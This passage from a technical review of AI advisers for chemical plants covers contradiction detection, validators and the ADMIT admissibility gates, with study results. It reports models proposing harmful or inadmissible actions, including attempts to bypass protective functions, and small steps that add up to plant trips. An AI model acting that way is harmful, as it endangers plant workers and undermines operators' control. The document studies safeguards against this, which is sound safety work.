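| No entry about the condenser since 18:00. | Recorded, may be incomplete | Shift log, checked at 02:14 |
| High column pressure, revision 7, in force. | Recorded | Document control system, checked at 02:14 |

The entry on the cause follows Vyas and Mercangöz, who require their diagnosing model to give evidence for and against each possible fault and suggest checks that would tell the faults apart. Here the check uses a reading from the control room, so nobody has to approach the condenser. The permit entry gives the operator a reason to call the fitters away before doing anything else.

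The valve has two entries because the plant has a record of the command sent to the valve but no measurement of its actual position. A single line reading "cooling-water valve 100% open" would repeat the error at Milford Haven by presenting the command as the valve's actual position.

The times matter because the message quickly goes out of date. By 02:19 the pressure would be about 1.25 bar and a third of the margin would be gone. The software should therefore keep updating the measured and calculated entries, and mark the diagnosis as old if the readings it was based on have changed.

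Only the diagnosis needs a language model. A decision in the acetone study could take minutes, and the operator should not have to wait that long to learn that people are working beside the condenser. Ordinary software can show the other entries immediately and add the diagnosis when it arrives.

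## Finding contradictions between instruments, records and advice

Even a complete message misleads the operator if one of its readings is wrong. On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, kept pumping flammable liquid into a distillation tower while its level gauge showed the level falling. The tower overflowed, and the explosion that followed killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). Other readings had contradicted the gauge for hours, but nobody put them together.

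### Texas City, 2005

The tower stood 52 metres tall, and its gauge covered only a 1.5-metre stretch near the bottom. Investigators worked out the true level afterwards.

| Time | Gauge reading | Level the reading implied | True level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 5:00 a.m. | 99% | 2.7 m | 4 m |
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% | 2.6 m | 20 m |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% | 2.6 m | 30 m |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% | 2.4 m | 43 m |
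| 1:04 p.m. | 78% | 2.4 m | 48 m |

The relief valves opened at 1:14 p.m., and the escaping vapour exploded six minutes later.

A gauge of this type measures how strongly the liquid buoys up a weight. Once liquid covers the weight, a further rise in level does not change the reading, but heating makes the liquid less dense and lowers the reading. The gauge was also calibrated for the wrong density. The falling reading did not surprise the operator, who expected the level to drop as the tower warmed up.

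The flow readings contradicted the level gauge. At 10:10 a.m., feed was entering at 20,000 barrels a day. The operator knew that the outlet valve was shut, although the outflow meter still showed 4,100 barrels a day. Even if that meter had been right, the tower would have been gaining 15,900 barrels a day, or about 660 an hour, yet the gauge showed a slow fall.

Inflow and outflow appeared on different screens, and no screen calculated the difference. HSE had recommended such a calculation after the Milford Haven explosion, but the startup procedure at Texas City did not include one, and the operators' training did not cover it. A program that subtracted one flow from the other would not have depended on the operator's alertness. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board says he was probably tired after 29 consecutive days of 12-hour shifts, and he was running two other units at the same time.

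Two instruments had disagreed even earlier, more than eight hours before the explosion. A separate switch should have sounded an alarm at a level equal to 78% on the gauge, but its mechanism had jammed, and it stayed silent when the night shift filled the tower to a reading of 99%. The operators did not know the switch's setting, so they could not have spotted the contradiction. The day operator later took the silence as confirmation that the level had dropped, but an alarm's silence is good evidence only if someone has tested the alarm recently.

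### Checking a level against the flows

The missing calculation is a mass balance. Material that enters a vessel must either leave it or stay in it, so engineers can check the instruments against each other with

residual = inflow − outflow − change in stored mass

A residual is the difference between an instrument's reading and the value expected from other measurements or physics. It stays close to zero when the instruments work correctly and there is no leak.

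Take a tank with 80 tonnes an hour entering, the outlet closed and a gauge that has shown no rise for 30 minutes. (All the figures in this example are invented.) The residual is

40 t − 0 − 0 = 40 t

The software has to compare this residual with the error it would expect from healthy instruments. If the inflow meter is typically wrong by 5%, it contributes an error of 2 tonnes. If the estimate of the change in stored mass is typically wrong by 2.2 tonnes, the two independent errors combine to give a standard error of √(2² + 2.2²), or about 3 tonnes. The residual is about 13 times that, far too large for ordinary measurement error. The software could detect the discrepancy after five minutes rather than half an hour, because the 6.7 tonnes unaccounted for by then are already three times the standard error for the shorter period.

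The residual does not identify the fault, which could be a stuck gauge, an inflow meter that reads too high, an outlet valve that lets liquid through, or a pipe leaking onto the ground. A "level gauge failed" message based on the residual alone gives one explanation without evidence against the others.

Mass balances also miss slow losses. If 80 tonnes an hour enter and leave, and each meter may be off by 4 tonnes an hour, the errors combine to about 5.7 tonnes an hour, so a leak of 5 tonnes an hour would not stand out. Watching for longer does not help if each meter's error is constant. Comparing the residual with its past values removes that constant error, so a new leak is easier to find than one already present when the comparison began.

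Machining has fewer flows to balance, but engineers can compare a finished part with a simulation of how the machine cut it. Hoang and colleagues attribute part of the measured error in their rotor blades to the machine straying from its path and part to a trend across successive blades, which suggests tool wear. They attribute the remaining systematic error to the blade bending under the cutter. Any mistake in the first two estimates also ends up in this remaining error, so an unusually large value is a reason to question the simulation before changing the tool's path.

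### Which instrument is wrong?

Two gauges on the same tank can reveal a fault but cannot show which one has failed. With three, the software can use the two that agree, unless a shared cause has made both wrong. The Texas City refinery had three devices for detecting a high level. The gauge was wrong, the switch had jammed, and the sight glass, a window for checking the level by eye, had been too dirty to use for several years.

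A second instrument is more useful if it works on a different principle. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board suggests measuring the pressure at the bottom of the tower. If the liquid was two-thirds as dense as water, a depth of 48 metres would have added about 3.1 bar there, while the 2.4 metres implied by the gauge would have added 0.16 bar, a difference an operator could hardly have missed.

Data reconciliation extends this idea to a whole plant by using mass balances as extra instruments. The software adjusts each measurement as little as possible until the balances close. It chooses adjusted values x̂ᵢ that minimise

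Σ ((x̂ᵢ − xᵢ) / σᵢ)²

where xᵢ is a measurement and σᵢ its typical error. Less accurate meters therefore receive larger adjustments.

Suppose meters read 100 tonnes an hour entering a splitter, and 60 and 35 leaving through its two outlets. These figures are again invented, with typical errors of 2, 1 and 2 tonnes an hour. The gap of 5 tonnes an hour is 1.7 times the combined standard error of 3, so ordinary measurement error could explain it. Reconciliation adjusts the three flows to 97.8, 60.6 and 37.2, so that the outflows add up to the inflow.

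If the last meter reads 25, then 15 tonnes are missing, which is five standard errors. The same calculation now gives 93.3, 61.7 and 31.7. These figures also balance, but the software has spread one meter's error to the two accurate ones. It must therefore test for a gross error before reconciling the readings. Identifying the faulty meter takes at least a second balance, which is often enough. If the 25-tonne stream feeds a tank whose own balance also fails, the meter that both balances share is most likely the faulty one.

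Operators should see the raw readings beside the reconciled ones. Reconciled figures add up, so showing them alone would hide contradictions that operators need to know about.

A language model can receive residuals too. Alhazmi gave his model a summary that included residuals calculated against a simulation of the plant in its usual condition. He did not simulate faulty sensors, so his results do not show whether the model would have used the residuals to identify one.

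### Patterns across many signals

Engineers can write a mass balance for a tank, but many relations in a plant have no simple formula. The fault monitor that Vyas and Mercangöz built learns them from data. It reduces its signals to 23 underlying patterns, called principal components, which account for 95.6% of the variation in its training data. The score Q, described earlier, is the squared distance between the actual readings and the closest set that fits these patterns. The monitor's other score measures movement within the patterns:

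T² = Σ tⱼ² / λⱼ

Here tⱼ is how far the plant has moved along pattern j, and λⱼ is how much it usually varies along that pattern. T² is large when the plant is running unusually hard or slowly.

An invented example with two signals shows the difference. A valve's opening and the flow through it normally rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.95. Each is measured on a scale where 1 is a typical departure from its average. If both are 2 above average, T² is 8/1.95, or about 4.1, and Q is zero. The plant is running harder than usual, but the two readings are consistent. If the valve is 1 above average and the flow is 1 below, T² is zero and Q is 2, which is 40 times its normal average of 0.05. Neither reading would set off an ordinary alarm, but together they suggest a blocked pipe, a stuck valve or a faulty meter.

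Vyas and Mercangöz tested their monitor on a reactor pressure sensor that had begun to give wrong readings. The monitor confirmed a fault within 1.0 minute. Q rose first, because the pressure reading no longer matched the signals around it. The fault began 15 minutes into the test, and the larger rise in T² came only at about 47 minutes.

The delay comes from the control loop's response. In their standard version of this fault, the sensor reads 1.2 bar too low. The loop closes the vent until the reading returns to its target of 3.0 bar, which would put the true pressure at 4.2 bar, above the 4.0 bar at which the safety instrumented system first acts. By responding to the false reading, the control system creates a real disturbance, and T² responds to that. With no intervention, the simulated plant tripped just over three hours after the fault began, so the early rise in Q left ample time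 to check the sensor.

Finding the cause was harder. In each of 20 scenarios, three methods ranked the possible causes when the monitor first confirmed a fault. Fixed rules ranked a true fault first in 14 scenarios, the language model GPT-5 nano in 15 and GPT-5 mini in 18. All three had a true fault in their top three in every scenario. Many of the errors confused faults with similar early symptoms, such as a restricted vent and a faulty pressure sensor. A second pressure gauge would usually distinguish these two, since its reading would match the first if the vent were restricted and differ if the sensor were faulty. Operators would therefore gain more from a short list of possible causes and the check that distinguishes them than from a single diagnosis.

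The monitor was trained only on data from the plant running at 70%, 85% and 100% load. A startup passes through conditions outside that data, so Q might stay high throughout even if every instrument is working. A mass balance needs no training data and remains valid during a startup, which is when the operators at Texas City needed one.

### When documents disagree

Conflicts between documents, or between a document and the plant, are harder to turn into a formula. Texas City had many of them.

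| Conflict | What happened | Could software have found it? |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure and valve position | The startup procedure required the outlet valve to be in automatic control. The operator kept it shut. | Yes, by comparing the written step with the valve signal |
| Repair record and startup | Staff had reported the level gauge as inaccurate. Supervisors postponed its repair until after the startup. | Yes, if the maintenance system listed the postponed repair |
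| Sign-off and equipment | A supervisor signed that all control valves worked, although staff had told him that one did not move. | No, because nobody had written a work order |
| Contractors' work and startup | Three contractor crews were still working inside the unit. | Yes, if the permit register listed their jobs |
| Tank log and startup plan | The log recorded that the tanks for the heavy product were filling up. A morning meeting ended with the understanding that the startup would not go ahead, but nobody told the crew. | The log entry, yes; the spoken decision, no |
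| Operating limits and installed equipment | The document gave a pressure limit of 4.8 bar for the tower. The true limit had been 2.8 bar since 2003. | Yes, by comparing it with the current equipment rating |

Most of these comparisons only require matching equipment tags, dates and numbers, which ordinary software does reliably. The false sign-off is more troubling because two people knew different things and only one version reached the records, so a search of the records would have shown no problem.

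Operators had departed from the written procedure for the outlet valve in most of the 19 startups of the previous five years, partly because they believed that following it could lose the flow to the furnace and shut the unit down. Software that flagged each departure would have repeated the same warning for five years. When a contradiction keeps recurring, managers have to correct either the procedure or the practice, because repeating the warning to the operator will not resolve it.

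Language models become useful when the conflict lies in free text. The night shift's log entry read, "Brought in some raff to unit, to pack raff with." ("Raff" is raffinate, the liquid that the tower separates.) The day operator took this to mean that the crew had filled only the tower, when they had also filled the heat exchangers and pipes. He therefore expected the tower's level to drop as that equipment filled. A model that checked only for contradictions would miss the problem, because the entry contradicts nothing. A better check would flag the entry as ambiguous while its writer was still on site to explain it.

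Before relying on a model to find contradictions, a plant has to measure how many it misses and how often it reports one that does not exist. The tests of related tasks described earlier suggest that misses will be common. The best model in the maintenance test by De Silva and colleagues often overlooked reversed conditions, a mistake similar to accepting a high-pressure procedure when the pressure is low. Kim's language models often kept a wrong diagnosis even when they were shown the right one, and resolving a visible disagreement should be easier than finding one among many documents.

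Because real conflicts are rare, even a low rate of false flags can mean that most flags are false. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model compares 200 pairs of records each shift and one pair truly conflicts. If the model finds 90% of real conflicts and wrongly flags 2% of the other pairs, it will average about four false flags and 0.9 real ones per shift, so fewer than one flag in five will be real. Cutting the false flag rate to 0.2% would make about 70% of flags real.

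Engineers can measure a model's miss rate by inserting known conflicts into old records. To measure its false alarm rate, they also need plenty of records that agree, including pairs with different wording and the same meaning. If the model finds all of 60 inserted conflicts, its true miss rate could still be as high as 5%.

### Advice that contradicts itself

An AI's advice can conflict with its own diagnosis or with the data it has just received. Vyas and Mercangöz reran six scenarios in which their agent had failed, giving two language models more information about the control loops and the process. In several of these trials, both models kept proposing more reflux while the reflux drum was running empty. Reflux comes out of that drum, so the advice made the shortage worse.

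Comparing the flows into and out of the drum reveals the conflict. In normal running, about 153 kilomoles an hour of condensed vapour enter the drum (a kilomole is a fixed number of molecules), 80 return to the column as reflux, and 73 leave as product. One of the simulated leaks removes another 100. If condensation continues at its normal rate, the drum still loses about 27 kilomoles an hour even when the control loop stops the product flow. Raising the reflux by 10 increases the loss to 37.

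Ordinary software can catch this mistake if engineers give it a table showing whether each action raises or lowers the contents of each vessel. The software then flags any recommendation that would drain a vessel the diagnosis describes as running low. The flagged advice may still be right, because an operator may accept a lower drum level to protect something more important, but the AI should then have to state that trade-off.

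Diagnoses that change over time need a different check. One of Alhazmi's trips happened after the model replaced a correct diagnosis with a wrong one. The software should still allow changes, so that wrong first diagnoses can be corrected, but it can check whether a new reading justified each change. If none did, or if the new diagnosis leaves earlier evidence unexplained, the operator should see both diagnoses and the time of each.

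### Thousands of false flags

Comparing everything with everything else produces many contradictions that aren't real. Suppose the software runs 500 checks a minute and flags any residual more than two standard deviations from its normal average. If the residuals follow the usual bell curve, 4.55% of healthy checks exceed that limit by chance:

500 × 0.0455 ≈ 23 false flags per scan

That is about 33,000 a day. The software could wait until the same check fails three times in a row. If the samples are independent, this leaves

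500 × 0.0455³ × 1,440 ≈ 68 false flags a day

Sixty-eight alarms a day would be nearly half of the 144 that are acceptable for one operator in a calm plant under current guidance. Real samples are also not independent, because a slow temperature swing or a change in feed can disturb a residual for several minutes. If a failed check has a 50% chance of failing again a minute later, about 4,100 false runs of three failed checks begin each day.

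A stricter limit reduces false flags but delays detection of a real fault. The table's figures apply to independent samples and a sensor whose readings suddenly shift by 2.5 standard deviations and stay there.

| Rule | False flags from 500 checks | Average time to flag the shifted sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Two standard deviations, once | About 33,000 a day | 1.4 minutes |
| Two standard deviations, three in a row | About 68 a day | 7 minutes |
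| Three standard deviations, once | About 1,900 a day | 3 minutes |
| Three standard deviations, three in a row | About one in 70 days | 48 minutes |

The last rule looks much worse for a fault like the failed reflux pump, which trips the simulated column in 6.9 minutes. A large fault would exceed either limit at once, so the stricter rule mainly delays the detection of small faults. Requiring three failures in a row can also miss an intermittent fault, such as a loose wire, because one normal reading resets the count.

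The plant can also rank flags by how much harm would follow if they were real, and interrupt the operator only for the most serious. Thirty checks on vessels that could overflow or burst would produce about four false flags a day under the two-deviation, three-in-a-row rule. Flags from the other 470 checks could go on a list for engineers to review each morning.

Ranking contradictions by seriousness depends on the quality of the hazard study behind it. At Texas City, a safety review had concluded that the tower could not credibly overfill, citing the level gauge and its alarm. The plant's list of critical instruments omitted both. A ranking based on those documents would have put the decisive contradiction near the bottom. It is safer to assume that the instrument has failed when judging how serious a contradiction is, since the contradiction is evidence that it may have failed.

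### From a flag to a decision

When the system flags a contradiction to the operator, the screen should show the conflicting information without choosing which is right. For the hypothetical tank, it could display: "40 t have entered since 02:00 and the outlet is shut, but the gauge shows no rise. A reading is wrong or liquid is escaping." A message such as "level uncertain" would omit the evidence that makes the problem urgent.

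The software should then name the most useful check, which is one whose result would differ between the likely causes and arrive before the operator has to decide. For example, if the supply tank has lost 40 tonnes, which the operator can see from the control room, the inflow is real. Measuring the level by hand would then show whether the receiving tank has filled or the liquid has gone elsewhere.

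Some checks require a person on site. Before sending someone, the control room should consider what hazards they might face, because taking a reading at a tank that may be overflowing is dangerous. Stopping the inflow first makes the visit safer, and the only loss is usually some production.

Until the contradiction is resolved, the operator should delay any irreversible action that depends on the disputed reading, such as dumping a batch because one thermometer shows it overheating, unless waiting is more dangerous than acting. If a tank filling at 80 tonnes an hour has room for another 60 tonnes, it will overflow in 45 minutes, so a ten-minute check is reasonable. If it has room for only 10 tonnes, it will overflow in 7.5 minutes, and the operator should stop the flow at once.

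No working instrument at Texas City could have shown how much liquid was in the tower. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board cites the distillation specialist Henry Kister, who advises against continuing a startup without a reliable level reading. Following that advice would have delayed production. Instead, the operators kept the feed running and treated the rising pressure as a problem in itself, venting the tower and reducing the heat. Opening the outlet valve in the morning would have prevented the accident, but they opened it at 12:42 p.m., and liquid did not begin to leave until 12:59. By then the liquid was hot, and it passed through a heat exchanger that warmed the incoming feed, which helped push liquid over the top of the tower.

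A contradiction can also remain unresolved when the shift changes. The alarm on the Texas City gauge stayed active throughout the startup, but the night shift had already acknowledged it, and crews expected it to sound whenever they filled the tower. A plant should keep an unresolved contradiction on the screen after someone acknowledges it, with the name of the person checking it. The outgoing operator should also explain it to the incoming operator in person.

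## Limiting and checking what the AI may recommend

An AI that recommended opening the outlet valve at Texas City at 12:42 p.m. could have identified the problem correctly and still given dangerous advice, because by then the hot outflow helped push liquid over the top of the tower.

*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) judges a proposed action separately from the diagnosis behind it, because a model may name the right fault but propose something the procedure forbids, or miss the fault but sensibly recommend holding the plant steady while someone checks. A plant can guard against bad advice by deciding in advance which actions the AI may propose and passing each proposal through a validator before the operator sees it.

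### Sorting actions by how easily someone can undo them

Before the AI goes into service, engineers can sort the actions it might recommend. For each action, they ask whether someone can undo it, how fast, at what cost, and until when. They use the answers to decide whether the AI may recommend the action freely, only with evidence and a recovery plan, only if a second person agrees, or never.

| Action | Can someone undo it? | How fast? | At what cost? | Until when? | Rule |
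|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small change to a control target | Yes, by restoring the old target | 8 to 33 minutes in the acetone plant | Some lost or off-grade product | While the plant has longer than that before a limit | Recommend freely |
| Starting a standby pump | Yes, by stopping it | Seconds | Little if the pump is fit to run, an injury if fitters have opened it | Until it starts, if it is unfit | Recommend with evidence and a recovery plan |
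| Venting a reactor | Only in part: the valve closes again, but the gas has gone | Seconds for the valve | Lost material, and a fire or poisoning if the gas reaches people | Until the valve opens | Require a second person |
| Adding a reagent | Usually not | – | From a spoiled batch to a runaway reaction | Until it enters the vessel | Require a second person |
| Bypassing an interlock | Yes, by removing the bypass | Seconds | None, unless the hazard arises meanwhile | Until the hazard arises | Never recommend |

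The times for the target change come from Vyas and Mercangöz, who measured how long each of the eight control loops in their simulated plant took to settle. Reactor pressure was the slowest. Because undoing a change takes time, an action is reversible in practice only if

time to notice the mistake + time to undo it < time left before the limit

If an operator needs 10 minutes to notice a wrong reactor-pressure target and the control loop needs another 33 to settle back, the plant must have more than 43 minutes to recover. If it has only 30, the same small change should be subject to a stricter rule.

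The settling times are also based on healthy equipment. When the reflux drum was leaking, lowering its level target let more liquid out. Restoring the old target would not have refilled the drum, because it was losing more liquid than it received even with the product line shut.

The evidence for the standby pump is a maintenance record and a permit register that show the pump is ready. The recovery plan is what the operator will do if the flow does not return, such as stopping the pump and cutting the steam.

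Venting needs more caution because a relief system can discharge flammable vapour among people, as the one at BASF did. A plant that vents to a flare, which burns the gas, could reasonably relax the rule. The second person should look at evidence the first did not use, and must be reachable in time. If the pressure is rising too fast for this check, the safety instrumented system should act. In the acetone plant, it opens the vents automatically at 4.0 bar.

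An AI should not propose bypassing an interlock to an operator who is trying to keep production going, although plants do bypass interlocks for testing and repair under their own written controls. In the accident formula used earlier, a trip that fails one time in 100 has q = 0.01. Bypassing it raises q to 1, which makes an accident 100 times as likely whenever something else goes wrong. By the four questions alone, a bypass would rank among the safest actions in the table because anyone can remove it in seconds, but the questions don't account for the danger while it is in place.

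### How small steps add up

An action that is harmless once can cause harm when repeated. In one of the simulated faults, the reactor's hydrogen vent gradually lost capacity. Working without a validator, the language model GPT-5 nano repeatedly cut throughput and changed the pressure target, each time within the permitted range. Together these changes upset the balance between the reactor and the column. The reflux drum ran low and the plant tripped at about 237 minutes, some 50 minutes after the simulation had repaired the vent.

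A limit on the size of each step doesn't prevent this. If the AI may cut throughput by up to 5% at a time, ten permitted cuts leave

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

or 60% of the original flow.

Alhazmi also limited how soon the model could change the same target again and how many actions it could take in a run. The three trips in his study still built up through steps that were acceptable individually, and he suggests future checks should follow the plant's whole course over time.

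A plant can start with a simpler limit on the total change since the incident began. The limit should cover connected equipment, because in the vent example changes to the reactor emptied a drum on the column. Once the total reaches the limit, the AI should recommend only holding, checking or shutting down until a person has reviewed the series of changes.

Dosing a reagent in small portions has the same weakness. It is safer than adding everything at once only if each portion reacts before the next goes in. If the vessel is too cold for the reaction to start, every portion appears harmless while the unreacted material accumulates. When the reaction begins, it can release the heat of all the portions together. The check before each addition should confirm that the previous portion has reacted, for example from the heat it gave off.

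### A closed list of actions

The sorting produces a list of actions that the AI may propose. Software can enforce the list by accepting only proposals in a fixed format, so that the AI has no way to express a forbidden action as a command. The acetone plant's list is short:

| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| Change a target | Moves the target of one of the eight control loops within a fixed range |
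| Change throughput | Raises or lowers the fresh feed |
| Start a standby pump | Starts the spare for a named pump |
| Operate auxiliary equipment | Requests hydrogen blowdown or emergency cooling, for example |
| Take no action | Leaves everything as it is |

The model could also acknowledge alarms and ask to reset certain interlocks after the plant had recovered. It could propose at most three commands at once. It could not move a valve directly, retune a control loop, change a trip limit or bypass the safety instrumented system.

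This list contains no command to shut the plant down in an orderly way or to call for help, although in some emergencies that is the only good advice. Alhazmi's list did include a shutdown. Misra and colleagues treat checking, holding and passing the decision upwards as proper actions, which a test should count as correct when the evidence is poor or the AI lacks the authority to do more.

A closed list controls only the commands. A language model usually adds an explanation, which can contain advice that is not on the list, such as a remark that the interlock may be too sensitive. An operator under pressure might act on that advice. The plant should either check the explanation for unlisted actions or build it from fixed phrases.

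### Four ways to check a proposal

A permitted action can still be wrong for the plant's current state, so each proposal needs its own check. The leaking reflux drum is a good test case for methods of checking. GPT-5 nano proposed lowering the drum's level target, which made the trip happen sooner.

The simplest validator compares the proposal with fixed limits. It checks that the command is on the list, the equipment exists and the value is in range. It can also check the size of the step and the time since the last one. This takes almost no time and always gives the same answer. However, a fixed range can't take account of a leak. The drum proposal passed because the validator allowed any target between 16 and 40 kilomoles, and the drum trips the plant only at 10.6.

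Admissibility rules ask whether the proposal is justified and permitted. The ADMIT framework (Admissible Decisions for Machine Interventions), which Misra and colleagues describe, requires the AI to submit a structured record with each action. Ordinary software then tests the record at a series of gates, and in the acetone study they worked as follows:

1. The record must be complete, and everything it refers to must exist.
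2. It must cite suitable evidence from a log of measurements, alarms and equipment states that the platform compiles. The model's own diagnosis does not count as evidence.
3. It must name the hazard that the action addresses.
4. The AI must have authority for this action in the plant's current state. Someone must have completed the required procedure steps, the stated confidence must be high enough, and an action that is hard to reverse must come with a recovery plan.

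The procedure for changing a target includes confirming that the loop is in automatic operation and that its measurement is sound. Opening the reactor's blowdown valve requires a recovery plan and evidence about the pressure. After a trip, the rules forbid any change of target.

The AI can have one of three levels of authority. An advisory system may explain, suggest checks and recommend calling someone. A supervised system may also propose limited corrective actions for a person to approve, and a constrained autonomous system may act within set boundaries. The plant can reduce the AI's authority during an incident, for instance when sensors become unreliable, but the AI cannot gain authority by arguing that the situation demands it.

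A proposal that fails any gate gets no score, however good it is otherwise. Misra and colleagues publish a weighted score for ranking the proposals that pass, in which admissibility has a weight of 0.20. With averaging alone, an unauthorised action could still score 0.80 if it did perfectly on everything else.

The rules are only as reliable as the engineers' description of the plant, and an action that passes them may still be unsafe. The drum proposal could pass all four gates with a well-completed record, because none of the gates predicts what the action will do.

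Simulation does predict it. The software copies the plant's current state into a model and runs it forward twice, once with the proposed action and once with no action. Vyas and Mercangöz ran both for 30 simulated minutes with the present faults still active. In one version, simulation adds a further gate to the ADMIT rules. It measures the remaining margin to each limit as

m = (L − x) / (L − x₀)

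for an upper limit, where x is the reading, L the limit and x₀ the normal value. The margin is 1 in normal running and 0 at the limit. The gate rejects an action if the plant would cross a limit, or if the smallest margin would fall more than 0.2 below what it would be with no action.

The column's pressure is normally 1.00 bar and the plant trips at 1.35 bar, so 20% of the margin is 0.07 bar. If doing nothing would let the pressure reach 1.20 bar, the gate would accept an action that raised it to 1.27 bar. The gate makes a new comparison for each later proposal, so three approvals in a row could use up 60% of the margin.

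Their other simulation method selects the best available action. It ranks proposals that restore normal running first, but if there are none, it can choose one that only delays a trip. Suppose the plant will trip in 10 minutes if nobody acts, and cutting the feed would delay the trip to 25 minutes. This method can accept the cut and schedule another decision 10 minutes later. The extra ADMIT gate rejects the cut because the plant would still cross a limit within the half hour, even though the 15 minutes gained might be enough to repair something.

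For the leaking drum, this method chose lower throughput and a higher top-temperature target, which reduced the need for reflux and kept liquid in the drum until the leak ended.

However, a simulation can mislead if it starts from a false reading, such as that of the faulty pressure sensor described earlier.

The remaining method uses a second language model as a judge. The judge receives the proposal, the plant's state, the diagnosis and the operating limits. It checks whether the action addresses the fault, moves the plant in the right direction, stays clear of the trip limits and is proportionate, then accepts or rejects the proposal with reasons. A judge is easy to set up because it needs no simulator or hand-written rules. But it does no calculations, and in this study it was a second call to the same model that had made the proposal, so it was likely to make the same mistakes.

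A plant should not count any of these validators as a protection layer. They usually depend on the same instruments as the AI, and few plants will build and test them as they would a safety instrumented system.

### Vyas and Mercangöz's 500 runs

Vyas and Mercangöz compared the methods on 20 fault scenarios. Ten had a single fault, such as a failed pump or a leak, seven had two, and three had three. Each fault lasted at least ten minutes after the plant would have tripped unaided, so an AI could not succeed by waiting. Without an agent, 18 of the 20 scenarios ended in a plant stop.

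There were five configurations: only the basic check of format and range, a language model as judge, simulation, the ADMIT rules, and the ADMIT rules plus simulation. After a rejection, the model could make another proposal, up to four in total. If none passed, the judge configuration and the two ADMIT configurations sent no new command.

In the first 100 runs, GPT-5 nano made a decision every five minutes for as long as the monitor detected a fault. In another 400 runs, four models (GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 8B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.2 3B) decided once when trouble began and again only if a new top-priority alarm sounded or another pump failed. The table shows plant stops out of 20.

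| Model and timing | No validation | Judge | Simulation | Rules | Rules plus simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano, event-driven | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B, event-driven | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B, event-driven | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, event-driven | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

Most of the improvement came from having an AI at all. By the column totals, the plant stopped in 43 of 100 runs with the unvalidated AI, compared with 90 if nobody had intervened. The rules reduced this to 32, simulation to 38, and the two together to 36. With the judge, the total was 46, slightly worse than with no validation.

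Validation mattered most when the model acted repeatedly or was weak. GPT-5 nano had more stops when it decided every five minutes than when it decided only at new events, and both the rules and the simulation removed the difference. The two sets of runs also used different methods of diagnosis and feedback, so more frequent decisions may not be the only reason for the extra stops. The choice of validator made almost no difference for Qwen3 and Mistral.

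Llama had the largest improvement in the table, from 13 stops to 7, but probably not because the validator blocked bad actions. In the four scenarios with a single failed pump, Llama did nothing without the rules but started the standby pump within 2.5 minutes with them. Rejecting proposals could not by itself have caused Llama to start the pump. Vyas and Mercangöz suggest that the structured record and the feedback guided the small model towards a usable command. If so, a plant might get part of the benefit by having the model fill in a well-designed form.

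Under repeated decisions, the judge raised Llama's stops from 13 to 15 and GPT-5 nano's from 9 to 11. In the GPT-5 nano runs, it let through some proposals that preceded a trip and rejected others that could have helped. It saved one scenario for GPT-5 nano in the event-driven runs. These results give little support for letting a model approve its own proposals, though a different and stronger judge might do better.

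Most configurations failed in the same seven scenarios, which probably explains why the number 7 appears so often in the table. Three involved the leaking drum, and the other four were the condenser failures described earlier, in which no permitted action worked on its own. The right advice in those four was to escalate, but a count of plant stops doesn't reflect whether the AI gave it.

Vyas and Mercangöz also tested the rules with 20 deliberately inadmissible proposals. The gates blocked 12, including all four attempts to bypass a protective function. A plant should run the same kind of test on its own rules and find out why any inadmissible proposal gets through.

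### How far the results can be trusted

Each combination of model, validator and scenario ran only once. GPT-5 nano's stops fell from 9 to 5, which is the strongest evidence of improvement if four scenarios improved and none got worse. Even then, chance alone would produce a split that one-sided in 2 × 0.5⁴, or 12.5%, of cases. For Llama's fall from 13 to 7, the probability is about 3% if six scenarios improved and none got worse, and 7% if seven improved and one got worse. The Llama result may well be real, but the smaller differences could disappear in a second run.

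The simulator used to check recommendations was an exact copy of the simulated plant and started from its true state. No real plant has such a model, so checking by simulation would probably work less well in practice. The rules might lose less of their effectiveness because they do not depend on predicting the plant's behaviour.

The plant's clock was also paused while the software worked. In the event-driven runs, GPT-5 nano took 8 seconds per decision without validation, 28 with the rules and 118 with simulation. All three times were shorter than the 294 seconds between detecting the failed reflux pump and the trip. With simulation, Qwen3 took 336 seconds and Mistral 405, so without the pause their advice would have arrived after the trip.

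All four models were small. Three have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and far larger models are now available. Alhazmi's strongest configuration did equally well without its validator, so validation may change fewer outcomes as models improve. His 39 runs were too few to show whether a validator would catch a rare dangerous error.

The study's most important limit is that it counted plant stops, which usually meant that the safety instrumented system had worked as intended. The count also includes runs that ended because the simulation failed numerically. The comparison therefore shows which validator kept production going in a plant where the trip logic always had correct readings, not which one would prevent deaths or releases. Vyas and Mercangöz also helped write the ADMIT framework, so the test of its rules was not independent.

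### A critic for titanium blades

Machining allows a different kind of check, because the software can usually finish its work before cutting starts. The rotor-blade system built by Hoang and colleagues includes a "critic", an AI agent that reviews each recommendation before the engineer sees it.

The critic confirms that the answer addresses the question. It traces every number to the output of a calculation program and every rule of good practice to a passage in the technical literature. It also checks that the correction is physically plausible, within the permitted size and in the right direction. If a blade is 0.003 inches too thick and the correction has the wrong sign, the next blade will be 0.006 inches too thick.

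The critic can accept the answer, send it back for revision or pass it to an engineer. After a fixed number of attempts, it must pass the case to the engineer, who receives the proposed correction, the checks it failed and the minimum extra information needed to decide. This is better than giving no response or retrying endlessly.

Hoang and colleagues tested the critic by running 75 questions on each of six language models, with and without it. They removed about 30% of the hints about which calculation programs to use. They scored the choice of programs from 0 to 1, deducting points for missing or unnecessary ones. The average score rose from 0.29 without the critic to 0.67 with it. In 61% of the cases with missing hints, the critic let the system find every program it needed.

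These figures show that the critic can repair a faulty calculation plan, but at 0.67 many plans are still wrong. The figures do not measure how often the critic would stop a harmful correction, and Hoang and colleagues did not cut new blades with the corrections.

If a correction leaves too much metal on the blade, the machine can often take another cut, but a blade with too much removed is scrap. A shop could therefore let the AI recommend corrections that leave metal on, and require a trial piece or a check by a second person for those that take more off. Similarly, Hoang and colleagues flag places where the deviation varies widely from blade to blade, so that the system makes smaller corrections there or requests human input.

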